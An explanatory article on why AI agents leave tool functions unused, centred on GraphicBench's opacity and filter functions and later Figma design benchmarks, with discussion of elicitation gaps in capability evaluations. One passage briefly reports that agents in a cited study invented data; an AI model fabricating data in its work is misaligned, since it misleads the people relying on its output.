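# Why AI agents leave advanced tool functions unused, and what this means for capability evaluations

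## How agents are given tools, and when non-use counts as underuse

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it search the web, run a program or edit an image, a developer gives it tools, which are operations that the model can request by name and that other software carries out. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until the task ends. Many agents have dozens of tools but use only a few. In *GraphicBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents plan graphic designs, the agents rarely used the functions for text opacity and photo filters. They may have been unable to use these functions, may not have thought of using them, or may not have needed them for the designs. Counting calls can't distinguish between these explanations, and the agents' scores would mean something different under each.

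### The tool-calling loop

Take the photo filter. A developer writes a definition of it with a name, a description in plain language and a set of parameters (in GraphicBench, the layer to change, the type of filter and its density). The definitions together make up the tool list. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, two guides for developers, describe practically the same exchange:

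1. The application sends the model the user's task along with the tool list.
2. The model either answers in ordinary text or emits a call, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters: photo filter, background layer, warming, density 40.
3. The application reads the call and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back with the result added.
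5. The model continues from there, with another call or a final answer.

The model never runs a tool itself or receives the code behind it. It receives only the tool's definition and any results that come back. The definition is also text, which OpenAI's system inserts into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. There it takes up space and costs money like any other input. All the information an agent has about a photo filter may be one entry in a long list.

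The scaffold, which is the program around the model, supplies the tools and their descriptions. By default, the model chooses whether to call a tool, but OpenAI's interface also lets the scaffold require a call, force one particular function, forbid calls, or permit only some of the listed tools.

The scaffold also controls when the model sees a tool. Long lists of tools use many tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the definitions for a typical set-up with five connected services at about 55,000 tokens, and warns that Claude picks the right tool less reliably when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. Both companies therefore let developers defer tools, so that the scaffold withholds their definitions until the model finds them with a search tool.

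How much the model can see of a deferred tool varies by system. In Anthropic's interface, the model starts with the search tool and any tools the developer chose not to defer. Under OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of a single deferred function, but for a function inside a group it may see only the group's name and description. Anthropic's *Tool search* covers the company's kit for building agents, which defers tools by default. Core tools such as the command shell and the file editor load at once, while other tools load only after a search and can drop out again when the kit condenses older messages to save space. An application could therefore include a photo filter in every request without the model ever seeing any information about it.

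### Four conditions for underuse

An agent underuses a tool on a given task when all of the following hold:

- the tool was available, so that a call to it would have run;
- the model could see it when it made its plan;
- using it would have improved the expected result by more than it cost;
- the agent did not call it.

Cost here includes money, time, room in the model's context and the risk of breaking something.

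The tool list and a raw count of calls show only that a tool was available and whether the agent called it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent works through 200 design tasks and calls the filter function in 2 of them. Its invocation rate, the share of tasks in which it calls the tool at least once, is 1%. A designer then reviews all 200 tasks and finds that a filter would have improved only 4 of them enough to be worth the trouble, including the 2 in which the agent used it. The invocation rate on those 4 tasks is 50%, and at most 2 of the 198 tasks without a call are cases of underuse.

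The same log gives different answers under other assumptions. If both calls fell outside the 4 tasks that needed a filter, the agent missed every opportunity and made two unnecessary calls. If only 2 tasks needed a filter and the agent used one on both, its usage rate was 100%, but if 100 tasks needed one, the rate was at most 2%. The 50% figure is also imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 4 runs from about 15% to 85%, so a benchmark with four tasks that need a filter is hardly enough to establish whether agents neglect filters.

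### Finding out whether a call would have helped

The condition about benefit is the difficult one, because it concerns a run that did not happen. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, made the missing runs happen. Seven models did each task three times: without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to them. If $s^{\mathrm{NT}}(x)$ is a model's score on task $x$ with no tool and $s^{\mathrm{AT}}(x)$ its score when it must use the tool, the benefit of calling is

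$$\Delta(x) = s^{\mathrm{AT}}(x) - s^{\mathrm{NT}}(x),$$

and a call is warranted when the expected $\Delta(x)$ exceeds the cost. On one set of 500 tasks the models had to describe people, places and other entities from real chat logs, and the tool was a web search. Four of the seven came out like this, with the share of tasks on which they searched in brackets:

| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
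|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen-3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral's model never searched, and it scored 0.13 points lower than it would have by searching on every task. Leaving cost aside, this is a clear case of underuse. But an invocation rate close to the ideal doesn't prove good judgement. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of tasks, against an ideal of 39%, yet it scored no better than with no search at all, because it searched when it didn't need to and held back when a search would have helped.

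The hindsight column is somewhat inflated, though, because it takes the better of two runs on each task. Where scores vary by chance, doing this would give a higher overall score than either run even if the tool were useless.

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether a tool will help. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 entities well and fell short on the other 350. Searching improved only 44% of the weak descriptions and made 32% of the good ones worse. An evaluator who counts every hard task without a tool call as underuse will therefore overcount.

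Another approach is to design tasks that require the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory is wrong. It also has 250 control tasks that provide the same tools but don't need them, and it scores the two sets separately. Across 19 models, the share of tool-requiring tasks with no valid call ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. Most models almost never called a tool on the controls, but Llama-3.1-70B called one on 78% of them and still skipped the tool on 24% of the tasks that required it. The total number of calls is therefore not a reliable measure of underuse.

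A model can also overuse tools on one kind of task and underuse them on another. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts results by whether a particular model needed the tool and whether the model called it. Qwen3-8B made many needless calls on arithmetic (38.2%), but on factual questions it missed needed calls (17.9%) more often than it made needless ones (13.2%).

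### Five reasons why an agent leaves a tool alone

An evaluator cannot tell from a log of calls why an agent didn't use a tool. The agent may not have needed the tool, may not have seen it, or may have seen it but not thought to use it. It may also have judged that the tool would use too many resources or be too risky, or it may have been unable to operate it.

Leaving a tool unused is not a fault when the task doesn't require it. Anthropic's guide advises against using tools for questions that a model can answer from its training. When a model has not seen a tool, a developer can address this in the scaffold by loading the tool's definition at the start or rewording a description that the search keeps missing.

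Not thinking of a tool is stranger, because the model has the definition in its context and could use the tool correctly, but its plan never connects the tool with the task. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) measures whether a model makes this connection separately from how well it uses the tool.

A prompt can easily lead an agent to treat tool calls as expensive. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tasks at three levels of difficulty. With a neutral prompt, the models made too many calls. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 on 750 easy tasks. A prompt that described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly reduced the number of calls, including calls the models needed. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and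 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy with the same prompt, so the harm depends on the model. It is also debatable whether an agent should be faulted for making fewer calls when its instructions told it to. If the calls really were expensive, it was right to skip some of them.

An agent that tries to call a tool and fails can look like one that chose not to call it. Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote that it was going to call one but failed to produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Soni's count of skipped tools includes such failures, because it covers every task that required a tool but had no valid, executed call. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has finer labels, which distinguish agents that identify no tool, identify the right tool but do not call it, pick the wrong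 tool, or use the right tool badly. Applying these labels requires reading what the agent wrote as well as what it called.

Under the four conditions, most of these reasons for non-use do not count as underuse. A tool the model was not shown fails the visibility condition, and a tool it did not need fails the benefit condition. A tool it cannot operate also fails the benefit condition, because a botched call improves nothing. Wu and colleagues report that Llama3.2-3B used a calculator on 97% of a set of hard arithmetic problems and got 2% of them right. When they capped its calls at 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The remaining cases, which do count as underuse, are those where the agent did not consider the tool or wrongly judged it not worth using.

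### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, while propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. An agent that applies a photo filter correctly whenever someone tells it to, and never otherwise, has the capability but lacks the propensity. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare both to the fragility of a glass, which describes what would happen if something struck it. On their account, measuring a capability means varying how demanding the task is and observing how the chance of success changes, while measuring a propensity means varying the incentives. A single benchmark score therefore measures neither capability nor propensity.

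*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats more capability as always helpful, whereas too little or too much of a propensity leads to failure. The tendency to call tools fits this description well, since needless searches made GPT-OSS-120B's good answers worse.

Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools, scaffold or training that brings out what a model can do, and it can raise a score substantially. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, with no change to the model itself, went from 49% to 74% on an internal test with a large tool library once it could search for tools instead of having every definition loaded at the start. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in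 training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could reach with better elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so nobody can be sure of having closed the gap, and there is no clear point at which to stop.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a test of hacking skill and never opens the debugger it was offered. If it can't use a debugger, 40% may be a fair estimate of its skill. If it can but didn't think to, a user could raise the score by adding one sentence to the prompt, and anyone who declared the model safe because of the 40% score would be relying on nobody writing that sentence. But a company that wants to deploy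 the agent needs to know what it does without such hints, and a score from runs in which the evaluators pointed out every useful tool would be too high for that purpose.

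## The graphic-design study that reported unused opacity and filter functions

GraphicBench is a set of 1,079 requests to design simple book covers, business cards, postcards and posters. Ki, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research published it in April 2025 together with GraphicTown, a program in which a language model plans each design and scripts carry out the plan in Photoshop, Illustrator and InDesign. The model can choose from 46 functions. In an appendix on the models' function choices, Ki and colleagues write that the agents "struggle to utilize advanced text and object manipulation functions". Their two examples are OpacityText, which makes text more or less transparent, and PhotoFilter. They report the same pattern for all six models they tested.

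Those models are long out of date. Five were small open models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and 27B, and Qwen-2.5 7B and 14B, with parameters in billions), and the sixth was GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), which tests frontier design agents, already cites GraphicBench as earlier work. The study is still worth reading closely because Ki and colleagues published their prompts, their list of functions, several plans by human designers and their grading instructions, so readers can check whether "struggle" is the right word. It probably isn't, because even a model that could use both functions well would have had little reason to use them here.

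### The functions, and how rarely the models chose them

GraphicTown splits the work among three expert roles, all played by the same language model. The Photo Editor works in Photoshop, the Vector Graphic Editor in Illustrator and the Layout Designer in InDesign. The list has four basic operations (such as creating and saving a document), 13 functions for drawing, 11 for text and 18 for imported objects such as pictures. Each role can use only some of these functions. All three have OpacityText, but only the Photo Editor has PhotoFilter and the six other filters, which imitate effects such as glass, watercolour and ocean ripples.

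Some functions went unused because the models rarely had access to them. Only the Vector Graphic Editor can draw shapes, and five of the six models almost never recruited it. That put the 13 drawing functions, more than a quarter of the list, out of their reach on nearly every design. Ki and colleagues suggest, sensibly, that few designs need anything drawn from scratch because the requests come with pictures.

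It is unclear how rarely the agents called OpacityText and PhotoFilter. The published chart shows each function's share of a role's steps, not its invocation rate, and groups every function with a share under 5% as "Others". The Photo Editor averaged 7.92 steps per design, so a filter that it applied once in 39% of its designs would make up only 4.9% of its steps and fall into "Others". So would a text-opacity function that the Layout Designer, which averaged 12.2 steps, called once in 60% of its designs. The real figures were presumably much lower, since Ki and colleagues had the full counts when they picked their examples, but they did not report them.

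### The model plans before it sees the functions

GraphicTown turns a request into a design in six steps:

1. A supervisor (the same model again) condenses the request and the picture captions into a design outline. The outline has fields for the background colour, for the wording, position, colour and size of each text, and for the file, position and size of each picture.
2. The supervisor recruits experts on the basis of three short job profiles, and writes each expert a one-sentence task.
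3. Each expert plans its part as a series of small steps in plain English, such as "Set the background color to light pink."
4. The supervisor merges the plans and tries to make each expert start from the file that the previous one saved.
5. The model receives the list of functions, matches each step of the merged plan to one function and fills in the parameters.
6. JavaScript code, which Ki and colleagues wrote by hand, runs the functions in order in the Adobe programs.

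The expert that plans the work at step 3 gets the outline, its task and a worked example, but the list of functions isn't provided until step 5. Suppose the expert plans to create a tagline, colour it white and centre it. Step 5 then yields CreateText, ColorText and AlignText, but not OpacityText, because no step in the plan is about transparency. In terms of the four conditions for underuse, the function was available but not visible to the model when it planned.

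This order of events makes a call to OpacityText unlikely, but not impossible. All of these models were trained on enough text about Photoshop that they could have planned a step to make text transparent without a reminder. The prompt for step 5 also lets the model add and edit steps, but only to make every step match a function. The order of events explains the unused filters less well, because the Photo Editor's job profile mentions filters, while none of the three profiles mentions opacity. The supervisor reads the Photo Editor's profile at step 2 and could have written "apply a warm filter" into that agent's task.

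The model also receives captions instead of the pictures, so it cannot notice that a photograph looks too cold or that two pictures clash. It doesn't see the finished design either. Human designers often adjust opacity or add a filter after seeing something they dislike in a draft, but GraphicTown has no step for this. The design agent in *Designer-RSI* (2026), by contrast, periodically renders its document, inspects the result and revises. GraphicTown's experts are planners that hardly qualify as agents, because a script carries out their plans and they never see the results.

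Ki and colleagues ran the five open models at a sampling temperature of 0, which may have made rare choices even rarer. At that setting, a model always writes the most probable continuation. If a model gave a filter step a 20% chance at a given point in every plan, and an ordinary step a higher chance, none of the plans would include the filter there.

### What the requests called for

GPT-4 wrote the requests by filling in templates. The poster template has slots for a background colour, pictures, a title with its position and colour, and an optional tagline. The other three templates differ mainly in what they call the text: a message on a postcard, a brand name on a business card, and a title and author on a book cover. No template has a slot for a filter or for text opacity. GPT-4 could have added these, since it was told to be as creative as possible, but none of the 15 GPT-4 requests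 in the paper's tables includes either. *PSBench*, a benchmark of 600 Photoshop tasks, does include filter use, so an agent that never uses a filter there leaves part of the work undone.

The pictures also had little need for a photo filter, because Ki and colleagues took them from OpenCLIPArt and Public Domain Vectors, two collections of vector illustrations. A warming filter can be applied to clip art of an Easter bunny, but few people would think the picture needed one.

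One sample request, for a postcard with the words "Think Happy!" on a background of roses, does include a semi-transparent white box behind the message. GPT-4 wrote the other postcard requests from a prompt that contained this sample, so some of them may include similar boxes. But a box is a drawn shape, and making it transparent requires OpacityDrawing, which only the rarely recruited Vector Graphic Editor has. A model that followed the request exactly would still not use OpacityText.

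The functions the models did use closely follow the design outline. Ki and colleagues list the three most common sequences of functions for each model, 18 in all. The table below compares the outline's fields with the functions in those sequences.

| Field in the design outline | Function | Sequences with it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | SetBackgroundColor | 18 |
| Wording of text | CreateText | 18 |
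| Colour of text | ColorText | 17 |
| Position of text | AlignText | 18 |
| Position of text | RepositionText | 4 |
| Size of text | ResizeText | 8 |
| Picture file | ImportObject | 18 |
| Size of picture | ResizeObject | 18 |
| Position of picture | RepositionObject | 18 |
| No field | ApplyFont | 6 |
| No field | AdjustHSL (hue, saturation, lightness) | 7 |
| No field | Any opacity function or filter | 0 |

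The zero in the last row is weak evidence, because these sequences cover only about a tenth of all the plans and a rare function is unlikely to appear among the most common sequences. The rows for Qwen-2.5 7B and GPT-3.5 are identical, including the number of occurrences, which is probably a copying mistake. In the rest of the table, with a few exceptions, the models used a function when the outline had a field for it.

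RepositionText is an exception. Every template specifies where the text should go. AlignText only sets text left, centre or right, while RepositionText moves it to given coordinates, yet 14 of the 18 sequences lack RepositionText. Misplaced text is also one of the most common faults in the failed designs that Ki and colleagues show, with titles off-centre or running past the edge of the page. They attribute such failures to poor spatial understanding and wrong parameter values, which may be right for many of them, but a plan that never moves the text will often leave it in the wrong place too. If GraphicBench contains a case of real underuse, this ordinary function is a better candidate than text opacity, because the requests make the benefit of calling it fairly clear.

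### AdjustHSL and ExportDocument

AdjustHSL changes a picture's hue, saturation and lightness. The templates contain no request for this and the outline has no field for it, but the function appears in 7 of the 18 sequences, across three models, and Ki and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 used it often as well. So the models could choose a photo-editing function without being asked to.

The models probably got AdjustHSL from the worked example in their prompts. The sample plan in the prompt for step 3 is for a romance novel's cover. Its ninth step adjusts the colours to match a pink moonlit theme, and its tenth saves the file. In the prompt for step 5, that ninth step becomes a call to AdjustHSL. All seven sequences that contain AdjustHSL place it immediately before SaveDocument, as the example does. In two of Llama's sequences, both calls come after the Layout Designer has exported the design,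 which looks more like copying than a judgement about colour.

The job profile mentions both hue adjustment and filters, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 used AdjustHSL often but not PhotoFilter. Of the two, only AdjustHSL appears in the worked example, but the example isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also often used AdjustBC, a brightness and contrast function that the example doesn't contain. Correcting colours may be a more common need than applying a filter. Ki and colleagues never ran the pipeline with a different example, so evidence on what worked examples do in general has to come from experiments that change the prompt.

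ExportDocument appears in all 18 sequences, but it isn't among the 46 functions in the printed list. The most likely source is again the wording of the prompts. The sample plan at step 4 ends with an instruction to export the finished cover as a PDF, and the Layout Designer's job profile includes exporting files. The human designers' plans also end with an export step, but they use SaveDocument for it, with "pdf" or "png" as the format. The models may instead have turned the English phrase directly into a plausible function name.

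If so, the plan's wording influenced the choice of function more than the list did, even though the list was in the prompt. That would fit the idea that a function missing from the plan was unlikely to be chosen at step 5. But the list the models received may have contained an ExportDocument function that the printed one omits. That would make it less surprising that several models arrived at exactly this name rather than, say, ExportFile or ExportPDF. It would also make conclusions drawn from the printed list a little less certain.

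### What human designers did with the same functions

Three graduate students with experience using Adobe's programs wrote 20 reference plans for GraphicBench, based on real designs that professionals had posted online. In the book-cover, business-card and poster plans that Ki and colleagues print in full, which have 80 steps in total, the students used 16 of the 46 functions. They didn't use OpacityText or any of the seven filters.

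One of the three plans does use opacity. The poster request asks for a large jellyfish illustration inside a black box and doesn't mention transparency, but the plan lowers the jellyfish's opacity to 80 to dim it. One might want a good design agent to make this kind of adjustment, and a model that never does is missing something. But the function, OpacityObject, applies to pictures, and one use in three plans is too little evidence to set an expected rate.

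Ki and colleagues treat the resemblance between the models' most common sequences and the human plans as a strength, but they describe the models' neglect of text opacity and filters as a struggle. The human designers neglected these functions too, so it is hard to call this a struggle in the models unless the designers were also struggling, or unless the models' requests differed in a way that made the functions more useful.

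RepositionText again looks different. The three human plans create eight pieces of text and reposition every one of them.

### What the grading rewarded

A plan could earn a full score without opacity or filters. GPT-4 graded each plan from 1 to 5 on whether it set the right background colour with enough contrast to the text, included the requested text, and handled the size and position of the pictures. For the finished designs, GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions based on the request ("Is the background yellow?") and a small vision model answered them. None of these checks gives credit for a filter that the request didn't mention.

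One measure may even have penalised designs that used filters. Ki and colleagues checked that a design contained the right picture by using template matching, which searches the finished image for a region that resembles the original file. A stained-glass or watercolour filter changes the picture's pixels, so it would tend to lower the match score.

Creativity was the one measure on which an effective filter could plausibly have helped. OpenAI's o1 model scored each finished design from 1 to 5 for originality and for elaboration, meaning how far it added worthwhile detail to the request. The averages were low, at 1.88 and 1.63. GPT-3.5, which often used the colour corrections, had the highest elaboration score, 2.00 against 1.46 to 1.66 for the others. But GPT-3.5 differed from the other models in many ways, and Ki and colleagues didn't compare designs with and without the extra functions.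 The models also weren't told in the planning prompts that anyone would grade their creativity.

The prompts for steps 1 to 5 all include the instruction to "be as concise and brief as possible". This may apply only to the wording of the output, since the step 3 prompt also calls for detailed, low-level subtasks. Even so, the instruction does little to encourage optional extras.

The limits on plan length are a clearer penalty. A plan counted as delivered only if it had at most 10 steps for one expert, 20 for two or 30 for three. On book covers, Llama-3.1 8B's plans averaged 31.3 steps, and only 9.2% counted as delivered. GPT-3.5's plans averaged 15.0 steps, and 87.3% counted as delivered. The prompts don't mention the limits, so the limits can't have discouraged a model from planning an opacity step, but a model with more elaborate plans would have scored worse. Ki and colleagues say that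 they based the limits on the average length of the human plans, but this seems inconsistent with the examples they print. All three human plans would have failed, with 32 steps for two experts on the book cover, 24 for two on the poster and 24 for one on the business card.

### Were these functions harder to call?

Judging by their parameters, OpacityText and PhotoFilter are no harder to operate than the functions the models preferred, although the word "advanced" suggests they are. OpacityText takes two parameters, the name of the layer and a number for the opacity. ColorText, which the models used all the time, takes four: the layer and separate values for red, green and blue. A model that can write a valid call to ColorText should therefore be able to write one to OpacityText. PhotoFilter takes three parameters, while the call to AdjustHSL in the worked example has four. It is harder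 to judge, without seeing the picture, whether a model would choose a good density for the filter.

The models did have trouble with functions. Ki and colleagues sorted the failed steps into five types of error. On average, 53.0% were dependency errors, in which a step relied on something that an earlier step had not produced. For example, an expert might try to import a file that nobody had saved. All the models were bad at passing work from one expert to the next, so some finished designs contain only the text or only the pictures. Wrong parameters accounted for 5.96% of errors, non-existent experts for 0.77% and badly formatted plans for 0.17%.

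The remaining 40% or so of the errors were invalid function names. For example, a model wrote ApplyArialFont when it should have called ApplyFont with "Arial" as a parameter. This was the largest category for Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 14B. The models got the names wrong even though the prompt at that point included the full list, so this is a weakness in using tools. If the models invented ExportDocument, it must account for a good part of these errors.

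Some of the invalid names may have been failed attempts to use the advanced functions, in which case "struggle" would be fair. A model that planned a transparent tagline might have called SetTextOpacity, which doesn't exist. The step would then have counted as an invalid function, and the chart would have shown no use of OpacityText. The paper doesn't break the invalid names down by what the model was trying to do, so we can't tell how often this happened. The low share of parameter errors doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only the functions that the models called.

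### What the study leaves untested

Ki and colleagues set out to measure how well models plan designs. They noted the models' limited use of opacity and filters along the way, but did not test what caused it. Their results support only the narrow claim that six models from 2025 or earlier, working through this pipeline on these requests, relied on a small part of the function list. The models may also have been unable to use the rest, but the study doesn't show whether they were.

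A few small changes to GraphicTown would have separated the possible explanations. A request for a half-transparent title would show whether a model can find and operate OpacityText when the task needs it. Moving the list of functions from step 5 to step 3 would show whether the models failed to plan for these functions because they hadn't yet been given the list. Replacing AdjustHSL with PhotoFilter in the worked example would show how much the models were copying that example. To call the original pattern underuse, someone would also have to change the opacity or add a filter in a sample of the finished designs, then ask designers which version is better without telling them which was edited.

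## Tool-use records from later design and editing benchmarks

The six models in GraphicBench planned their designs without seeing the function list, the pictures or the finished result. Later benchmarks tested newer models as agents that see the tools from the start, and most of these agents can look at their work and revise it. The agents still do most of their work with a few tools. Those that use more kinds of tool do better on some tasks and worse on others, and there are good reasons to doubt that the variety itself causes these differences.

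### Newer agents also rely on a few tools

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 human workers with four agents on 16 work tasks, including the design of a logo and a company landing page. The agents could click and type in ordinary applications, but they nearly always wrote programs instead, even for design work (their rate of program use was 93.8%). The human workers did the same steps in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. For the landing page, one agent drew with a Python image library, another wrote HTML, and ChatGPT's agent called an image generator. An agent that never opens the design application may therefore be doing the job with other tools. The agents succeeded much less often than the humans, but their choice of tools may not be the reason, because Wang and colleagues also found that they invented data and failed to read files.

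Agents outside design show a similar pattern. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) gives agents physics engineering problems and counts their tool calls. On its design tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 293.2 calls to the command shell and Fable 75.6, while agents searched or read the web fewer than five times per task. The paper warns that these counts don't measure how effective the work was. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenClaw, two agent programs with dozens of built-in tools, make most of their calls to a small subset. It treats the other tools as a burden because their definitions take up room in the prompt. They may be a burden on average, but a tool that an agent needs once in 200 tasks can still be worth listing.

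### Variety went with better copies and worse edits

*CANVAS* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more varied tool use is associated with better designs. It gave five models 50 tools for Figma, an application for designing app screens and web pages. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the frontier. In 298 of the 598 tasks, the agent had to rebuild a mobile screen from a picture, starting with an empty canvas. In the other 300, it had to change an existing screen by altering an attribute such as colour or size, inserting a component, or switching between light and dark colours. Each agent had up to 50 turns and could render the canvas to check how it looked.

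GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at rebuilding screens and also used more kinds of tools. For example, either model might make a "buy" button once and copy it wherever the screen needed another, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to draw each component separately. Copying saves turns and keeps the buttons identical, but Jeong and colleagues point out that an agent that copies a badly made button repeats the mistake.

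The five models compared here differ in many other ways. The more successful models also took more turns, and an agent that gets further through a screen has more occasions to use a new tool, so the variety of tools they used may be partly a result of doing well. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about as well or better without the Figma tools, when they wrote the whole screen as HTML in a single reply. On a measure of whether the copy would draw a viewer's eye to the same places as the original, GPT-4.1 scored 0.649 with HTML and 0.612 with the tools, and Gemini scored 0.696 and 0.630. However, the HTML version isn't an editable Figma file, which matters to a designer who wants to keep working on it.

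For the modification tasks, three designers listed the tools that each edit required. If $U$ is the set of different tools an agent used on a task and $R$ is the designers' list, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|U \cap R|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{diversity} = |U|.$$

Suppose the designers list two tools for recolouring a button, one to inspect it and one to set its fill. An agent that uses both, and also resizes the button and changes its opacity, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a diversity of 4. The table gives each model's averages over all 300 edits, except in the last two columns, which cover only the 100 attribute changes. The final column gives the share of those changes in which all four of the benchmark's similarity scores rose.

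| Model | Precision | Recall | Diversity | Diversity, attribute changes | All four scores rose, attribute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.997 | 4.31 | 3.61 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.543 | 1.000 | 5.44 | 3.40 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.566 | 0.963 | 4.14 | 3.27 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.568 | 0.990 | 3.63 | 3.02 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.594 | 0.977 | 3.41 | 2.31 | 31% |

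Recall is the column most relevant to underuse, and it is close to 1 for every model. When an edit clearly required a tool, the agents almost always used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell short only on inserting components, where its recall was 0.93. A software error ended 7 of 100 Flash runs before the first call, which would explain the whole shortfall if the average includes those runs. A tool counts as used even if the agent gave it the wrong values, so high recall doesn't mean the edits were good. The designers also listed only what each edit required, so recall doesn't measure whether an agent missed an optional improvement, such as a subtle shadow.

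The agents' more common fault was using tools that weren't on the list. For each edit, Jeong and colleagues counted how many of the four similarity scores rose. This count had a correlation of 0.149 with precision and −0.365 with diversity. Both correlations are statistically significant, but the one with precision is very weak. The one with diversity is stronger, and on attribute changes, the fewer kinds of tool a model used, the more of its edits improved on every score, a pattern that held across all five models. But the difference between 24 and 31 successes out of 100 is small and could easily be chance.

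Jeong and colleagues conclude that using too many kinds of tool made the edits worse. It may have, since an unnecessary resize can spoil a screen that only needed a new colour. But bad edits could also lead to more kinds of tool being used, because an agent that botches its first attempt will often try other tools to repair it. The mix of tasks may also contribute. GPT-4.1 used 8.31 kinds of tool to insert a component and 3.40 to change an attribute. If insertions are harder to get right, pooling the two tasks would produce a negative correlation between tool variety and edit quality even if the extra tools did no harm. GPT-4.1 also used the most kinds of tool overall, yet it had the best average on all four similarity scores.

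Records like these can show that variety and quality go together on a given kind of task, or that a newer model uses a tool that older ones didn't use, but not that a model would have done better with more or less variety, because nobody ran the same model on the same task both ways. They also don't show what happened to text opacity. One of the 50 tools sets opacity, but Jeong and colleagues report calls only by broad category. They also left out Figma's blur and texture effects because Figma still labelled them as beta features.

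### Auto-layout, and benefits that a screenshot doesn't show

Auto-layout is a better-documented case of a neglected function. It makes Figma rearrange and resize a container's contents when something in it changes, so that a longer label, for example, pushes the next button along instead of covering it. *ClearFairy* (2025) tested an agent with 49 Figma tools and found that it had limited success in using auto-layout as a human would. In the CANVAS tasks, changes to auto-layout sometimes pulled elements apart or pushed them off the screen, so Jeong and colleagues told the models to enable it "only when confident". An agent that did not use auto-layout in these tasks was following instructions, and this was probably the right choice.

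A year later, *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven much stronger models on 84 design briefs that required 783 screens in total, with no reference picture to copy. The agents had four tools, one of which runs any JavaScript code inside Figma. A list of tool calls would therefore show that every agent used this tool for all of its design work, but not what it did with the tool. Huang and colleagues instead examined the operations the agents performed in Figma.

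In every run, Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the supplied design system (the fonts, variables and reusable components) before changing anything. GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Fable 5.1 did so in only 14% to 29% of runs. Opus also performed 0.95 auto-layout operations per new frame, created 20 components per screen, and used shared styles and variables more systematically. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly used auto-layout and placed most elements at fixed coordinates.

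The table compares some of the results. The win rate comes from professional designers, who compared pairs of designs without knowing which model had made them. Three AI judges scored layout quality from screenshots, and deliverable quality from the names and nesting of the layers in the Figma file.

| Model | Designers' win rate | Layout quality | Deliverable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
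| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 87.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 48.8% | 64.4% | 81.1% |

GPT-6 Astra's screens looked at least as well laid out as Opus's, so avoiding auto-layout didn't visibly hurt them, but its files were less well organised. Designs from two other models show how organisation affects editing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each designed an app with a section listing a tour guide's languages, and their designs received similar scores for looks. Sonnet put the section in a named frame with auto-layout, so a designer can find it and move it as a unit. DeepSeek placed the heading, labels and bars directly on the screen, so a designer has to select every piece to move them.

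Whether GPT-6 Astra underused auto-layout therefore depends on what the client wants. If the client wants a picture of an app, Astra lost nothing, and it finished much faster than Opus. If a team is going to edit the file for months, auto-layout would probably have been worth the trouble. But Huang and colleagues didn't have anyone edit the files, so they didn't measure this benefit.

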